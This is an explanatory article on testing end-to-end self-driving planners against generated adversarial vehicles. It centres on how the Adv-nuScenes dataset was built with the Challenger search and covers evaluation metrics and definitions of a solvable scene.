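# Testing autonomous driving planners against adversarial surrounding vehicles, with Adv-nuScenes as the main example

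## Driving planners, surrounding vehicles and the basic measures

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. In older systems, one program detected other road users, a second predicted their movement, and the planner worked from those results without access to the camera images. An end-to-end planner is a single trained network that turns sensor images into a planned path. Researchers mostly train and score these networks on recordings of ordinary traffic, so it is unclear how they respond when a nearby car drives aggressively. *Challenger* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) introduces Adv-nuScenes (Adv-nuSc) to test this. The dataset has 156 generated scenes, and in each one a vehicle drives in a way meant to create difficulty for the self-driving car.

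The ego vehicle is the car that the tested planner drives, and every other road user in the scene is a surrounding agent. An adversarial vehicle is a surrounding vehicle whose path the test's designers or their software chose in order to make driving hard for the ego vehicle. The logged trajectory is the path that the ego vehicle's human driver took in the original recording.

### From six images to a three-second path

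The network takes in six camera images covering all directions around the car, plus a coarse command (turn left, turn right or go straight) in place of a navigation system. It outputs a list of waypoints, which are positions on the ground relative to where the car is now. A three-second path has six waypoints, one per half second. The network plans again when the next images arrive, usually with some memory of earlier frames.

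Most designs go from input to output in similar steps. The network first condenses the pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that encode what is where. It uses these to detect and track the surrounding agents, place a 3D box around each one, and map the nearby lanes and road edges. It then forecasts how each agent will move, often as several possible futures with a probability for each. Finally, the planning head combines all of this with the command to produce the ego path.

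That looks a lot like the old chain, with two differences. In training, an error in the final path leads to corrections in the earlier steps, and the steps pass on learned features as well as finished boxes. As a result, a perception mistake need not ruin the plan. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports cases in which the planned path stayed reasonable although the tracking step had missed an object. The same differences make it hard to tell which step caused the error when a path does go wrong.

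### Four planners

Xu and colleagues ran four planners on Adv-nuSc. They differ in how they represent the scene and in how they arrive at a path.

UniAD, the system of Hu and colleagues, converts camera images into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid of features. Separate modules use this grid to track agents, map the road, forecast motion and predict which cells other road users will occupy. The planning head produces one path, which a correction step at run time shifts away from cells predicted to be occupied. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it organised all the earlier tasks around the final plan.

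*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces UniAD's dense maps with vectors. Lane dividers, road edges and crossings become short chains of points, and each agent's forecast becomes a set of motion vectors. The planning head uses the features behind both the map and the forecasts to output a single path. Only during training, VAD penalizes paths that come too close to another agent (3 m along one axis, 1.5 m sideways), near the road edge or depart from the lane's direction. It has no separate collision correction at run time.

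*SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the BEV grid with a list of objects, each with its own features and its own box or line. The network forecasts the other agents' motion and plans the ego vehicle's in parallel, because each influences the other. It proposes six candidate paths for the given command, sets the score to zero for any path that would collide with a forecast agent, and selects the path with the highest score.

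DiffusionDrive (Liao, Chen and colleagues, *DiffusionDrive*, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover clean data from noisy data. It starts from trajectory anchors, a fixed set of template paths that the designers obtained by clustering human driving. It adds a little noise to these anchors, removes the noise in two steps using the scene features as a guide, and scores the resulting paths. For nuScenes, the dataset described next, Liao, Chen and colleagues replaced the planning module of SparseDrive with their own (*Supplementary Material for DiffusionDrive*, 2025). A difference between the two planners' scores is therefore fairly direct evidence of the planning module's effect.

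All four planners learn largely by imitation. VAD's imitation term is the average absolute difference between the planned waypoints and the logged ones. A network trained this way learns little about dodging if no driver in the recordings had to do it.

### nuScenes

The recordings come from nuTonomy, a company that ran self-driving taxis. It first released the dataset in 2018 and released the full version in 2019, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025). The original paper, *nuScenes* (2020), describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded by a car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner). Twice a second, the scenes are labelled with 3D boxes for 23 classes of object. Each labelled frame can serve as one test sample. The planner receives the images for that moment, and the evaluator compares its path with the next three seconds of the recording. The validation part,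 which researchers keep back for testing, has 150 scenes and 6,019 samples, or about 40 per scene.

Most nuScenes traffic is calm. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead. It also tests a rule that continues straight at the current speed. The rule's paths were on average 0.83 m from the human driver's, compared with 1.25 m for a VAD variant that received no information about the ego vehicle's own motion, and the two collided about equally often. A small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, turning and command, but no images, matched the best planners on both measures. *TAD-E2E* (2025), which presents a larger rival dataset, also criticizes nuScenes for its simple scenes and homogeneous driving. A good score on nuScenes is weak evidence that a planner handles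 other vehicles well, because a planner can get one while largely ignoring them.

### L2 error and open-loop collision rate

L2 error is the distance in metres between the planned position and a reference position at the same moment, usually the one on the logged trajectory. If the planner puts the car at $(\hat{x}_t, \hat{y}_t)$ and the human driver was at $(x_t, y_t)$, the error at time $t$ is

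$$\sqrt{(\hat{x}_t - x_t)^2 + (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}.$$

Papers report it for 1, 2 and 3 seconds, together with the mean of those three values.

The open-loop collision rate is the share of planned paths that collide with something. The evaluator places the ego vehicle's box at each planned waypoint and checks whether it overlaps the labelled box of any surrounding agent at that moment. Papers also report this measure at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and the "average collision rate" is the mean of the three. Collisions are usually more frequent late in the path, which makes the average lower than the three-second rate.

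An invented example illustrates the two measures. The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s, and a car from the left lane cuts in ahead of it. Both cars are 4 m long and 2 m wide and point straight ahead, and all positions refer to their centres. The human driver slowed down, but the planner's path continues at constant speed.

| Time | Planned position | Logged position | Other car | L2 error | Planned box overlaps other car? |
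|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 m ahead | 10 m ahead | 16 m ahead, 3 m left | 0 m | No |
| 2 s | 20 m ahead | 18 m ahead | 25 m ahead, 1 m left | 2 m | No (1 m gap) |
| 3 s | 30 m ahead | 24 m ahead | 33 m ahead, same lane | 6 m | Yes |

This path has an average L2 error of about 2.7 m and counts as a collision at 3 seconds. If the car had braked steadily instead, reaching 8.5, 14 and 16.5 m, it would have hit nothing, but the average L2 error would have been about 4.3 m. The safe path is worse by L2 error alone, which is why researchers focus mostly on the collision rate in adversarial tests.

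Implementations of the overlap test differ. Earlier code drew the surrounding agents onto a grid with half-metre cells, which produced false collisions when the ego vehicle passed close to a small obstacle. It also treated the ego vehicle's heading as constant. Sun and colleagues corrected both flaws by estimating the heading from the waypoints and checking directly whether the boxes overlap. Li and colleagues kept a grid but reduced its cells to 0.1 m.

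These choices affect the results. For the published VAD model, three papers report the same average L2 error of 0.72 m, but its average collision rate on the same validation scenes is 0.22% in the paper by Jiang and colleagues, 0.21% in that of Sun and colleagues and 0.54% in that of Li and colleagues. UniAD's run-time correction lowered the average collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% in Li and colleagues' evaluation (while sending far more paths over the road edge), but raised it from 0.25% to 0.61% in Sun and colleagues' evaluation. Neither paper isolates the reason, but comparing collision rates across papers seems unwise unless the checking code is the same.

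Ordinary nuScenes scenes also produce too few collisions to separate good planners from each other. On 6,019 samples, a collision rate of 0.26% is about 16 colliding paths. Sun and colleagues report rates of 0.08% for the small version of SparseDrive and 0.06% for the large one, a difference of about one path.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The tests described so far are open-loop, meaning that the evaluator scores the planner's output but that output never changes what happens next. At the next sample, half a second later, the ego vehicle is back where the human driver actually was, whatever the planner proposed. Small errors therefore cannot build up into large ones, and the planner cannot correct a bad path before the predicted impact. The surrounding agents do not react either. If the planned path brakes harder than the human did, a recorded car behind may drive straight through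 it, and the evaluator counts a collision that a real driver might have avoided. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle follows the planner's output and the next images depend on it, so the collision rate is the share of test runs that end in a crash. Closed-loop tests come closer to showing whether a planner would crash when driving, but they need a simulator that can produce both believable images and believable reactions from other drivers, and Li and colleagues regard both as unsolved problems. Open-loop tests on nuScenes have the advantage of real images. The Adv-nuSc results are also open-loop, but they use generated images. A collision rate of 7% there means that 7% of planned paths overlap another object's box, not that the planner crashes on 7% of drives.

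### Aggressive vehicles and misperceived ones

A surrounding vehicle can disrupt a planner in two ways. It may do something difficult to handle, such as cutting in or lingering in a blind spot. The cameras then show the vehicle's true position, and the boxes that the evaluator uses for the overlap test move with it. Or the vehicle may behave normally while the network's estimate of it is wrong, because glare hides it, a camera fails, or the detection step puts its box two metres off. In this second case nothing on the road has changed, so the paths that were safe before are still safe and the logged trajectory remains a good reference.

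The logged trajectory is a less reliable standard when an aggressive vehicle is added, since the human driver never met that vehicle. Xu and colleagues discard any scene in which the ego vehicle could not safely follow its logged trajectory, so in Adv-nuSc that path at least avoids a collision. A human who noticed the cut-in might still have braked, and a planner that did the same would have a higher L2 error.

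The two disturbances also require different fixes. A planner that fails to detect a car needs better perception, whereas one that detects the car but wrongly predicts that it will stay in its lane needs better forecasting or more varied training data. Both disturbances can occur in the same test. Adv-nuSc targets aggressive behaviour, but its camera views come from an image generator, and flaws in those images could also disturb perception.

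To test misperception on its own, Li and colleagues fed corrupted images to a version of VAD that also receives the ego vehicle's speed. With simulated snow, the average open-loop collision rate was 0.32%, compared with 0.33% for uncorrupted images. Completely blank images reduced the detection score to zero, but the collision rate rose only to 0.54%. These small changes probably reflect how easy the ordinary scenes are and VAD's reliance on the ego vehicle's speed, more than robustness to faulty perception.

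Planners are much more likely to collide in scenes with an aggressive vehicle. Xu and colleagues measured an average open-loop collision rate for VAD of 0.26% on the nuScenes validation scenes and 7.05% on Adv-nuSc, about 27 times as high.

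## Deciding what the adversarial vehicle may do

What testers allow the adversarial vehicle to do heavily affects a collision rate like VAD's 7.05%, and it also determines what a failure means. If the adversarial vehicle swerves into the ego vehicle from half a metre away, every planner will crash, but if it stays in its own lane, almost none will. Before generating any scenes, testers therefore have to choose the adversarial vehicle's aim, the ego path it works against (its target), the limits on its driving, and whether it can adjust its path during the test.

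### Aim and target

The adversarial vehicle can be set to pass close to the ego vehicle without contact or to drive on a collision course with it. Xu and colleagues chose the close pass for Adv-nuSc for three reasons. Their motion simulator cannot compute what happens after a crash, their image generator was trained only on crash-free recordings, and a scene with a collision may leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid it. Only the last reason concerns the quality of the test, since the other two are limits of the tools.

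In a close-pass scene, the ego vehicle is safe if it follows the human driver's logged trajectory. A collision is therefore a clear failure, because the planner must have left that trajectory to hit the other car. Avoiding a collision is weaker evidence, since a planner can do so without detecting the other car at all. In a collision-course scene, keeping to the target path leads to a crash, so a planner that avoids one has usually responded to the other car. A crash counts against the planner only if the ego vehicle could have avoided it.

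Targeting the logged trajectory takes the least computation because the search for an adversarial path doesn't need to run a planner. Every planner also faces the same scenes, so their scores are comparable. Alternatively, the tester can target the planner under test and look for situations that this particular planner handles badly. If that planner is too slow to run inside a search, the tester can substitute a simpler one, but the failures carry over only to the extent that the two planners drive alike.

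*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) measured how much it matters which planner the scenes are designed to defeat. It searched for difficult scenes against each of four driving systems, then tested the systems on each other's scenes. One system, P3, collided within five seconds in 32.0% of the scenes found against itself, but in only 6.8% of those found against a simple imitation model, which is less than its 8.5% on unmodified traffic. A planner can therefore look robust merely because the tester aimed at a different one. But if each planner is tested on scenes aimed at itself, the planners face different scenes and their collision rates are not directly comparable.

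### Limits and reactions

Designers usually require the adversarial vehicle to stay on the road, move as a car can and hit no third party. Most model its motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel and computes each new position from acceleration and steering angle. This rules out sliding sideways or turning on the spot, but does not by itself prevent the car from braking or cornering harder than its tyres allow.

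That gap seems to matter in practice. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi et al., 2026) used 9.43 m/s² as a reference for hard braking, based on published tyre tests. Peak acceleration exceeded that value for 41.9% of Challenger's adversarial vehicles and 3.3% of RiskStage's. The exact share deserves some caution, because the paper was comparing a rival system with its own and peak acceleration is sensitive to small jumps in position. Still, some failures in Challenger's scenes may come from manoeuvres that few real cars could perform, and such failures are weaker evidence about safety on the road.

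In most of these tests, the software fixes the adversarial vehicle's path beforehand and replays it. If the planner brakes earlier than expected, the adversarial vehicle still drives to the planned meeting point, but the ego vehicle hasn't reached it, and the test becomes easy. A scripted vehicle behind the ego vehicle can also run into it, as recorded traffic can. An adversary that reacts to the ego vehicle would avoid both problems, but each planner would then face different behaviour, and the tester would have to show that the reactions are believable.

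A scripted adversary can also appear in a closed-loop test, but then only the ego vehicle reacts.

### Four earlier methods

AdvSim tests driving systems that rely on lidar. Its search changes the acceleration and turning of a nearby car, and a simulator recomputes the lidar scans, including which objects the car now hides. The driving system plans from these scans, and the plan gets a higher score if it leads to a collision or departs from the human driver's path. The search uses this score to choose its next attempt, so it needs only the system's output. About 75 attempts per scene were enough. Averaged over the four systems tested, the open-loop collision rate within five seconds rose from 13.9% to 32.8%.

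Wang and colleagues also required that the adversarial car not hit other road users or an ego vehicle following its logged trajectory, so Challenger's main solvability rule already existed in 2021. Because of this rule, the human driver's path remained a valid training example in the altered scene.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) dropped this rule. Its method, STRIVE, searches for a collision and then checks whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it. A model trained on nuScenes traffic turns a short list of numbers for each road user into a plausible path. STRIVE adjusts those numbers until a vehicle hits the ego vehicle, while penalizing unlikely driving. The penalty is weaker for the vehicle closest to causing the crash, because the training data contains no crashes.

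STRIVE targeted a replay of the logged trajectory and a rule-based planner that replanned five times a second. The search could not directly calculate how a small change in traffic would alter the planner's path, so the traffic model included a stand-in for the planner, which the software kept refitting to the planner's real output. The rule-based planner collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before alteration. A second search then kept the other vehicles on their paths and looked for a safe ego path. It found one for 86.8% of these collisions, and for 82.4% of those with the replayed log. It failed most often on collisions from behind.

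The learned traffic model also made the attacks less extreme. Rempe and colleagues compared it with a search that used only a bicycle model and penalties. With the traffic model, the adversarial vehicle had an average acceleration of 0.98 m/s² instead of 2.00 and left the drivable area in 10.8% of scenes instead of 16.5%.

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) targeted the planner under test in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a graphics engine. In each round, the planner drives through the scene and can respond to the other cars. The search then calculates how to change those cars' steering and acceleration commands to bring the nearest one closer to the ego vehicle. It ignores how these changes affect the planner's input and hence its decisions. This makes the calculation approximate, but the search is faster and works with planners whose internals do not allow the exact calculation.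 The attacks succeeded 20% more often than those from searches that only tried variations and compared scores. For training, *KING* kept only scenes that a rule-based expert program could solve when given exact positions instead of sensor data.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, needed fresh scenes throughout training, so speed mattered more. A forecasting model proposes several paths for one other car, each with a probability $P_i$. The software compares them with the ego vehicle's most recent runs through the same scene, which have probabilities $Q_j$, and selects the path with the largest value of

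$$P_i \sum_j Q_j C_{ij}.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is zero if path $i$ and run $j$ never collide, and $\alpha^k$ if they first collide at time step $k$. The constant $\alpha$ is at most 1, and a value below 1 gives later collisions less weight because forecasts become less certain further ahead. The simulator replays the selected path as a script while the ego vehicle drives. The adversarial vehicle therefore targets the recent driving behavior of the planner under training.

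Zhang and colleagues do not check whether the planner has any way to escape. That is probably tolerable in training, where an impossible scene mostly wastes some effort, but in a test an impossible scene would count as a failure of the planner.

### Why the planners saw no realistic camera images

None of these four methods gave photorealistic camera images to a vision-based planner. KING came closest by attacking TransFuser, which uses a front camera and lidar, but CARLA's graphics engine produced both inputs. KING also attacked a planner that reads an exact bird's-eye-view grid. AdvSim altered only laser scans, STRIVE's planners received the tracks of other vehicles, and CAT worked with simulated vehicle states, according to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Stuttgart and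 Mercedes-Benz.

For STRIVE this was deliberate, since Rempe and colleagues wanted failures that occur even with perfect perception. A more general obstacle is the amount of computation required. All four methods improve an attack by trial or repeated adjustment, and a vision-based planner would need new images each time. Seyam and colleagues report that generating one realistic six-camera clip of 5.4 seconds takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. They estimate that a set of 50 scenes, at roughly sixty attempts per scene, would take 4,300 GPU-hours. Suitable generators were also new, and the one used for Adv-nuSc dates from 2024, after all four methods.

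Xu and colleagues avoided most of this computation by targeting the logged trajectory and generating images only for finished scenes. Seyam and colleagues targeted the planner, but their search used a distilled copy of it that reads bird's-eye-view (BEV) data.

### Four definitions of a solvable scene

Challenger requires the ego vehicle's logged trajectory to stay safe. This rule is easy to check, and the safe path is known to be physically possible because a human drove it. But the rule excludes every scene in which the ego vehicle has to do something different from the recording.

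Seyam and colleagues accept such scenes if they can compute an escape. They keep the attacker's path fixed and search for an ego path that stays on the road, avoids all other road users, keeps within the car's motion limits and still follows the route. They reject the scene if no such path clears the attacker by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay. This check removed 15% of the attacks. The delay allows time to notice the threat, and the margin excludes escapes that depend on a near miss.

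RiskStage reverses Challenger's rule by requiring that the ego vehicle collide if it follows the logged trajectory. At least one response from a fixed set must prevent the collision. These responses change the ego vehicle's speed, its sideways position or both, with up to 9.43 m/s² of added acceleration and up to 15 m of sideways movement. A response must keep the ego vehicle on the road and avoid all traffic. It may begin as soon as the adversarial vehicle starts its manoeuvre, and RiskStage requires no margin like the 4 m used by Seyam and colleagues.

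Xie and colleagues also tested a version of the search that leaves out road edges and other traffic when judging the responses. With this version, 15.0% of collision courses had no workable response, compared with 1.0% when the search took the whole scene into account. An escape that looks easy when only the two cars are considered can thus be unavailable on a real street. Even the full check covers only this set of responses and assumes that the other drivers never adjust.

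In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) create each threat together with a way for the ego vehicle to avoid it. They pick a point on the logged trajectory, time the threat to arrive there with the ego vehicle, and compute either a swerve that starts about 25 m before that point or a stop that starts about 15 m before it. A moving head-on threat requires a swerve, and they discard the scene if none exists. They also exclude threats whose direction is too similar to the ego vehicle's, which removes rear-end situations that demand no active response and leaves crossing and head-on threats. Out of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a drivable path for the threat, and 188 scenes remained after selection and quality checks.

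### One cut-in under all four definitions

All numbers in this example are invented. The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s in the right lane of a two-lane road, and its logged trajectory continues at that speed. The only other car is in the left lane, with its centre 16 m ahead of the ego vehicle's, and drives at a constant 5 m/s. It moves into the ego vehicle's lane over the next two seconds. Both cars are 4 m long, so the gap between bumpers starts at 12 m and shrinks by 5 m every second. If the ego vehicle follows the logged trajectory, it hits the other car after 2.4 seconds.

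Xu and colleagues would discard this scene because the logged trajectory is no longer safe. Seyam and colleagues would keep it because the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision. After the one-second delay the gap is 7 m, and braking at 5 m/s² brings the ego vehicle down to the other car's speed one second later, with 4.5 m still between them. Xie and colleagues would also keep it, since the logged path leads to a collision and braking at 5 m/s² is far below their limit.

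Stopping from 10 m/s within 15 m requires a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s², or somewhat more with a safety margin, so a stop is possible. Theocharous and colleagues would probably still reject the scene because the two cars travel in nearly the same direction. They could keep it if the other car came out of a side road instead.

Changing the other car's starting position or speed gives different verdicts:

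| Other car at the start (invented) | Ego vehicle on its logged trajectory | Xu and colleagues | Seyam and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Theocharous and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m ahead, 10 m/s | Stays 5 m behind | Keep | Keep | Discard | Probably discard |
| 16 m ahead, 5 m/s | Collides after 2.4 s | Discard | Keep | Keep | Probably discard |
| 10 m ahead, 5 m/s | Collides after 1.2 s | Discard | Discard | Keep | Probably discard |

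When the car is 9 m ahead and moving at the same speed, the planner is safe if it does nothing. The scene passes the escape check of Seyam and colleagues, although their search would try to change it so that the vehicles are on a collision course. A planner that fails here has made the situation more dangerous itself, perhaps by speeding up.

In the 16 m version, a failure means the planner did not brake or steer enough, even though it had a full second to notice the car and needed only about half the available braking. This comes closest to what most people would call a driver's mistake.

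The 10 m version is harder to interpret. After one second only 1 m is left, and avoiding contact would take 12.5 m/s², more than the tyres allow. If the ego vehicle brakes immediately, it needs only about 2.1 m/s², so the scene is solvable under RiskStage's definition. A planner that crashes here could physically have avoided it, but an attentive human would probably have crashed too.

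## How the Adv-nuScenes dataset was built

Challenger is the name of both the paper by Xu and colleagues and the software that produced Adv-nuSc. The software starts from a recorded nuScenes scene and gives one surrounding vehicle a new path. Every other road user, including the ego vehicle, keeps its recorded path. The software searches for the new path using only boxes and road areas seen from above, and it generates camera images at the end.

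### Choosing the vehicle

Xu and colleagues built Adv-nuScenes from the 150 validation recordings of nuScenes. In each recording, they randomly selected up to ten vehicles that come close to the ego vehicle. Each selected vehicle served as the adversarial vehicle in a separate run, so one recording could yield up to ten altered scenes.

nuScenes-Atk, a later dataset in the same style, replaces the random choice with a risk estimate. According to Sun Yat-sen University's *Dataset Card for nuScenes-Atk*, the dataset's software finds the stretch of each recording with the highest potential risk and uses the vehicle that poses the greatest risk to the ego vehicle there. It has 150 scenes and 6,019 samples, the same as the nuScenes validation split, which suggests that it contains one altered version of each recording in that split.

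### Sampling candidate paths

The software generates many possible paths for the chosen vehicle using a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise rather than from template paths as DiffusionDrive does. Xu and colleagues trained this model on nuPlan, a dataset with 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). By comparison, the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes total less than six hours.

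The model has learned what human driving looks like as a sequence of positions, but it receives no information about the scene, such as where the road or the other cars are. Many of its paths are therefore useless on a particular street, and later steps have to remove them.

There is some evidence that withholding the surroundings from the diffusion model helps, although it seems wasteful. Challenger's search comes from *Diffusion-ES*, by Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), who developed it to plan the ego vehicle's own path. They tested it on eight unusual driving instructions, such as weaving through dense traffic, and it did much worse when the diffusion model also received the surroundings. They attribute this to the surroundings narrowing the range of paths that the model treats as likely. Sudden cut-ins are also rare in recorded driving, so a model without scene information can probably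 generate them more easily.

### Making the paths drivable

A sampled path is only a list of positions, and the chosen vehicle may not be able to follow it. The vehicle may be longer or less agile than the cars in nuPlan, for example. The software therefore simulates an attempt to drive each path.

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller, repeatedly compares the vehicle's position with the desired one and chooses steering and acceleration commands that reduce the difference without being larger than necessary. The kinematic bicycle model from the previous section then computes the resulting motion. If the sampled path has a kink that no car could drive, the simulated vehicle takes a smoother line. In the 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues add that they adapt the bicycle model's parameters to the selected vehicle.

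The software scores the simulated path because that is the path the vehicle would actually follow. Xie and colleagues measured peak acceleration and found that this step does not keep every manoeuvre within the limits of real tyres.

### The score

Each path receives a score for its next 12 timesteps, and lower scores are better:

$$S = 5R + 10C + D.$$

$R$ measures departures from the road, $C$ measures collisions and $D$ measures the distance to the ego vehicle. The first two are weighted sums over the timesteps $t = 1, \dots, 12$:

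$$R = \sum_t w_t\,(m_t + 0.2\,k_t), \qquad C = \sum_t w_t\,h_t.$$

At each timestep, $m_t$ is 1 if the centre of the adversarial vehicle is off the road, $k_t$ is 1 if at least one of its corners is, and $h_t$ is 1 if it collides with any other vehicle, including the ego vehicle. Each is 0 otherwise. The weight $w_t$ falls quadratically from 1.0 to 0.85, so an early violation is penalised slightly more than a late one.

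For the distance term, the software adds up the distances $r_t$ between the centres of the adversarial vehicle and the ego vehicle. It then rescales the sum so that the closest path in the current batch gets 0 and the most distant one gets 1:

$$d = \sum_t v_t\,r_t, \qquad D = \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}.$$

The weight $v_t$ rises linearly from 0.7 to 1.0, so closeness counts most at the end. Each path also starts with a random score of up to 0.001, which matters only for breaking ties.

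These weights determine how the search balances closeness against staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The closest path in the batch scores 1 point better for closeness than the most distant one. The penalty for having a corner off the road is at most 1 point per timestep, so a path that briefly crosses the kerb can score better than a more distant one that stays on the road. Xu and colleagues deliberately kept this penalty small because human drivers occasionally cross the kerb too. The penalty rises to 5 to 6 points per timestep if the vehicle's centre and corners are all off the road, and a collision adds a penalty of 8.5 to 10 points.

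The score has no penalty for driving against the direction of the lane or running a red light, and the diffusion model cannot make either less likely because it has no information about lanes or lights. The score also doesn't directly include speed, so a car 8 m ahead that is braking hard counts the same at that moment as one that is pulling away, although the braking car is far more dangerous.

Because the distance term covers all 12 timesteps, a car that stays beside the ego vehicle scores better than one that briefly comes equally close and then drives off. This may be why tailgating, lane blocking and blind-spot intrusions appear in the results although nobody specified them. The score also uses the ego vehicle's recorded future positions, which a real aggressive driver would have to guess.

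Xu and colleagues describe a collision check that counts two vehicles as colliding whenever the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their widths. It rules out a collision if the distance exceeds the sum of their lengths, and compares the vehicles' actual boxes only at distances in between. Taken literally, the width rule is too strict. Two cars that are each 2 m wide can drive side by side with their centres 3.5 m apart, which leaves 1.5 m between them, but the rule would count this as a collision. The right threshold would be half the sum of the widths, and the description may just omit the halving. If the code does use full widths, Adv-nuSc has fewer tight side-by-side passes than it could have.

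Xu and colleagues chose all these weights from general observation and did not tune them thoroughly, so better settings may exist. But there is no sign that they fitted the weights to particular planners.

### Resampling three candidates

After scoring a batch, the software draws a new batch of the same size from it. It can draw a path several times or not at all, and the probability of drawing path $i$ is

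$$P_i = \frac{e^{-T S_i}}{\sum_j e^{-T S_j}}.$$

This is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Challenger uses a temperature $T$ of 1.0. A higher value would concentrate the draws on the best paths, and a lower one would make weak paths more likely to be drawn.

Suppose there are three candidates. The first passes close to the ego vehicle without touching anything. The second comes slightly closer, but its corners leave the road at two timesteps in the middle, when $w_t$ is about 0.96. The third comes closest and hits the ego vehicle at the last timestep.

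| Path | Road term, $5R$ | Collision term, $10C$ | Distance term, $D$ | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass without contact | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Corners off the road twice | 5 × 0.2 × (0.96 + 0.96) ≈ 1.9 | 0 | 0.1 | about 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Collision at the last timestep | 0 | 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 0.0002 |

The distance terms are calculated as if the three paths came from a larger batch, in which another path is the most distant and has $D = 1$. For simplicity, the probabilities cover only these three.

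One round of resampling practically eliminates collisions, but the search needs several to concentrate on close passes because its preference for closeness is much weaker. A harmless path that keeps as far away as any in the batch has a score of 1.0, so the software draws it almost half as often as the close pass and nearly three times as often as the path with two road violations. In a single round, the closest path without violations is at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be drawn as the most distant one. Over four rounds, that advantage would grow to about 55 to 1 if the paths and their relative distances stayed the same.

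### Noise, denoising and the next planning step

Resampling only copies existing paths. To get new ones, the software adds a limited amount of noise to each copy and lets the diffusion model remove it again. If $\tau$ is the list of positions in a path and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the noisy version is

$$\tau' = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}}\;\tau + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the original survives. With a value near 1, the model returns a variation of the same manoeuvre, perhaps a cut-in that starts slightly earlier. With a value near 0, it would produce an unrelated path.

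Noise alone would mostly make a path jagged. Denoising makes it look like human driving again, so the search tries fewer paths that nobody would drive. Yang and colleagues compared this method with two standard searches that use no diffusion model, on the simple task of following a lane at a target speed. Its average lane error was 0.61, compared with 2.34 and 3.29 for the other two. They used batches of 128 paths. Their model had 100 denoising steps, but they added only five steps of noise to make the first variations and one step to make the last.

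Challenger runs five rounds. In each round it simulates and scores the batch of paths, and after each of the first four it resamples and varies them. After the fifth round, it keeps the best path. Xu and colleagues say this is the path with the highest score, but lower scores are better in their formulas, so they presumably mean the lowest.

The adversarial vehicle then drives the chosen path for 12 timesteps, and the procedure repeats from its new position. The released code works with scene data at 12 frames per second. If a timestep is one frame, the software plans one second at a time and needs about 20 planning steps per scene. Because this horizon is so short, the search may, for example, choose the position closest to the ego vehicle now but leave the adversarial vehicle stuck behind a parked truck a second later. The rising weight $v_t$ helps a little because it favours paths that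 end close to the ego vehicle.

### From finished paths to 156 scenes

Once a path covers the whole scene, the software checks that the adversarial vehicle hits nothing and that the logged trajectory is still safe. Xu and colleagues also discarded a scene before generating images if the adversarial vehicle

- collided with another vehicle,
- left a square of 100 by 100 m centred on the ego vehicle, or
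- never came close to the ego vehicle, for example by being directly ahead of it, behind it or beside it.

They ranked the remaining scenes by the distance part of the score and generated images for the highest-ranked ones. The ranking presumably uses the distance before rescaling, because $D$ only compares paths within one batch. Finally, they manually checked a random subset of the scenes.

None of these filters removes a scene because the adversarial vehicle left the road. The score makes long departures from the road unlikely, but short ones can remain. The *Adversarial Driving Scene Generation Challenge*, a competition based on Challenger, is stricter. Entrants may change the path of exactly one vehicle, which must stay within the road boundaries at all times and keep a minimum distance from the ego vehicle. The organisers test four planners on the altered scenes, and the entry with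 the highest average collision rate wins.

Adv-nuSc contains 156 scenes with 6,115 samples, about as many as the nuScenes validation split. It has images from six cameras and 225,085 labelled boxes for 12,858 objects. Each scene has roughly 82 objects on average, only one of which follows a path that Challenger designed. These paths include cut-ins, overtaking on either side, weaving through a traffic jam and pulling out abruptly from a parking space.

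There were at most ten vehicles in each of 150 recordings, and so at most 1,500 runs, which means at least about one run in ten ended up in the dataset. The dataset has more scenes than there are recordings, so at least one recording appears more than once. Scenes from the same recording share the street, the weather, the ego vehicle's path and nearly all of the traffic, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of scenes from separate recordings would.

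Because the ranking selects the closest passes that the search found, a collision rate on Adv-nuSc measures how planners handle those passes. It is weak evidence of how often planners would collide around typical aggressive drivers. Ranking by distance may also favour slow, dense traffic, where cars are close together anyway.

### What scoring and refinement contribute

To find out which parts of the method matter, Xu and colleagues ran Challenger with and without its main steps on 20 randomly chosen validation recordings. They reported the share of samples that Challenger generated successfully and in which UniAD collided.

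| Version of Challenger | UniAD's open-loop collision rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.17% |
| Scoring, but no refinement over several rounds | 3.49% |
| Refinement, but no scoring | 0.13% |
| Neither | 0.80% |

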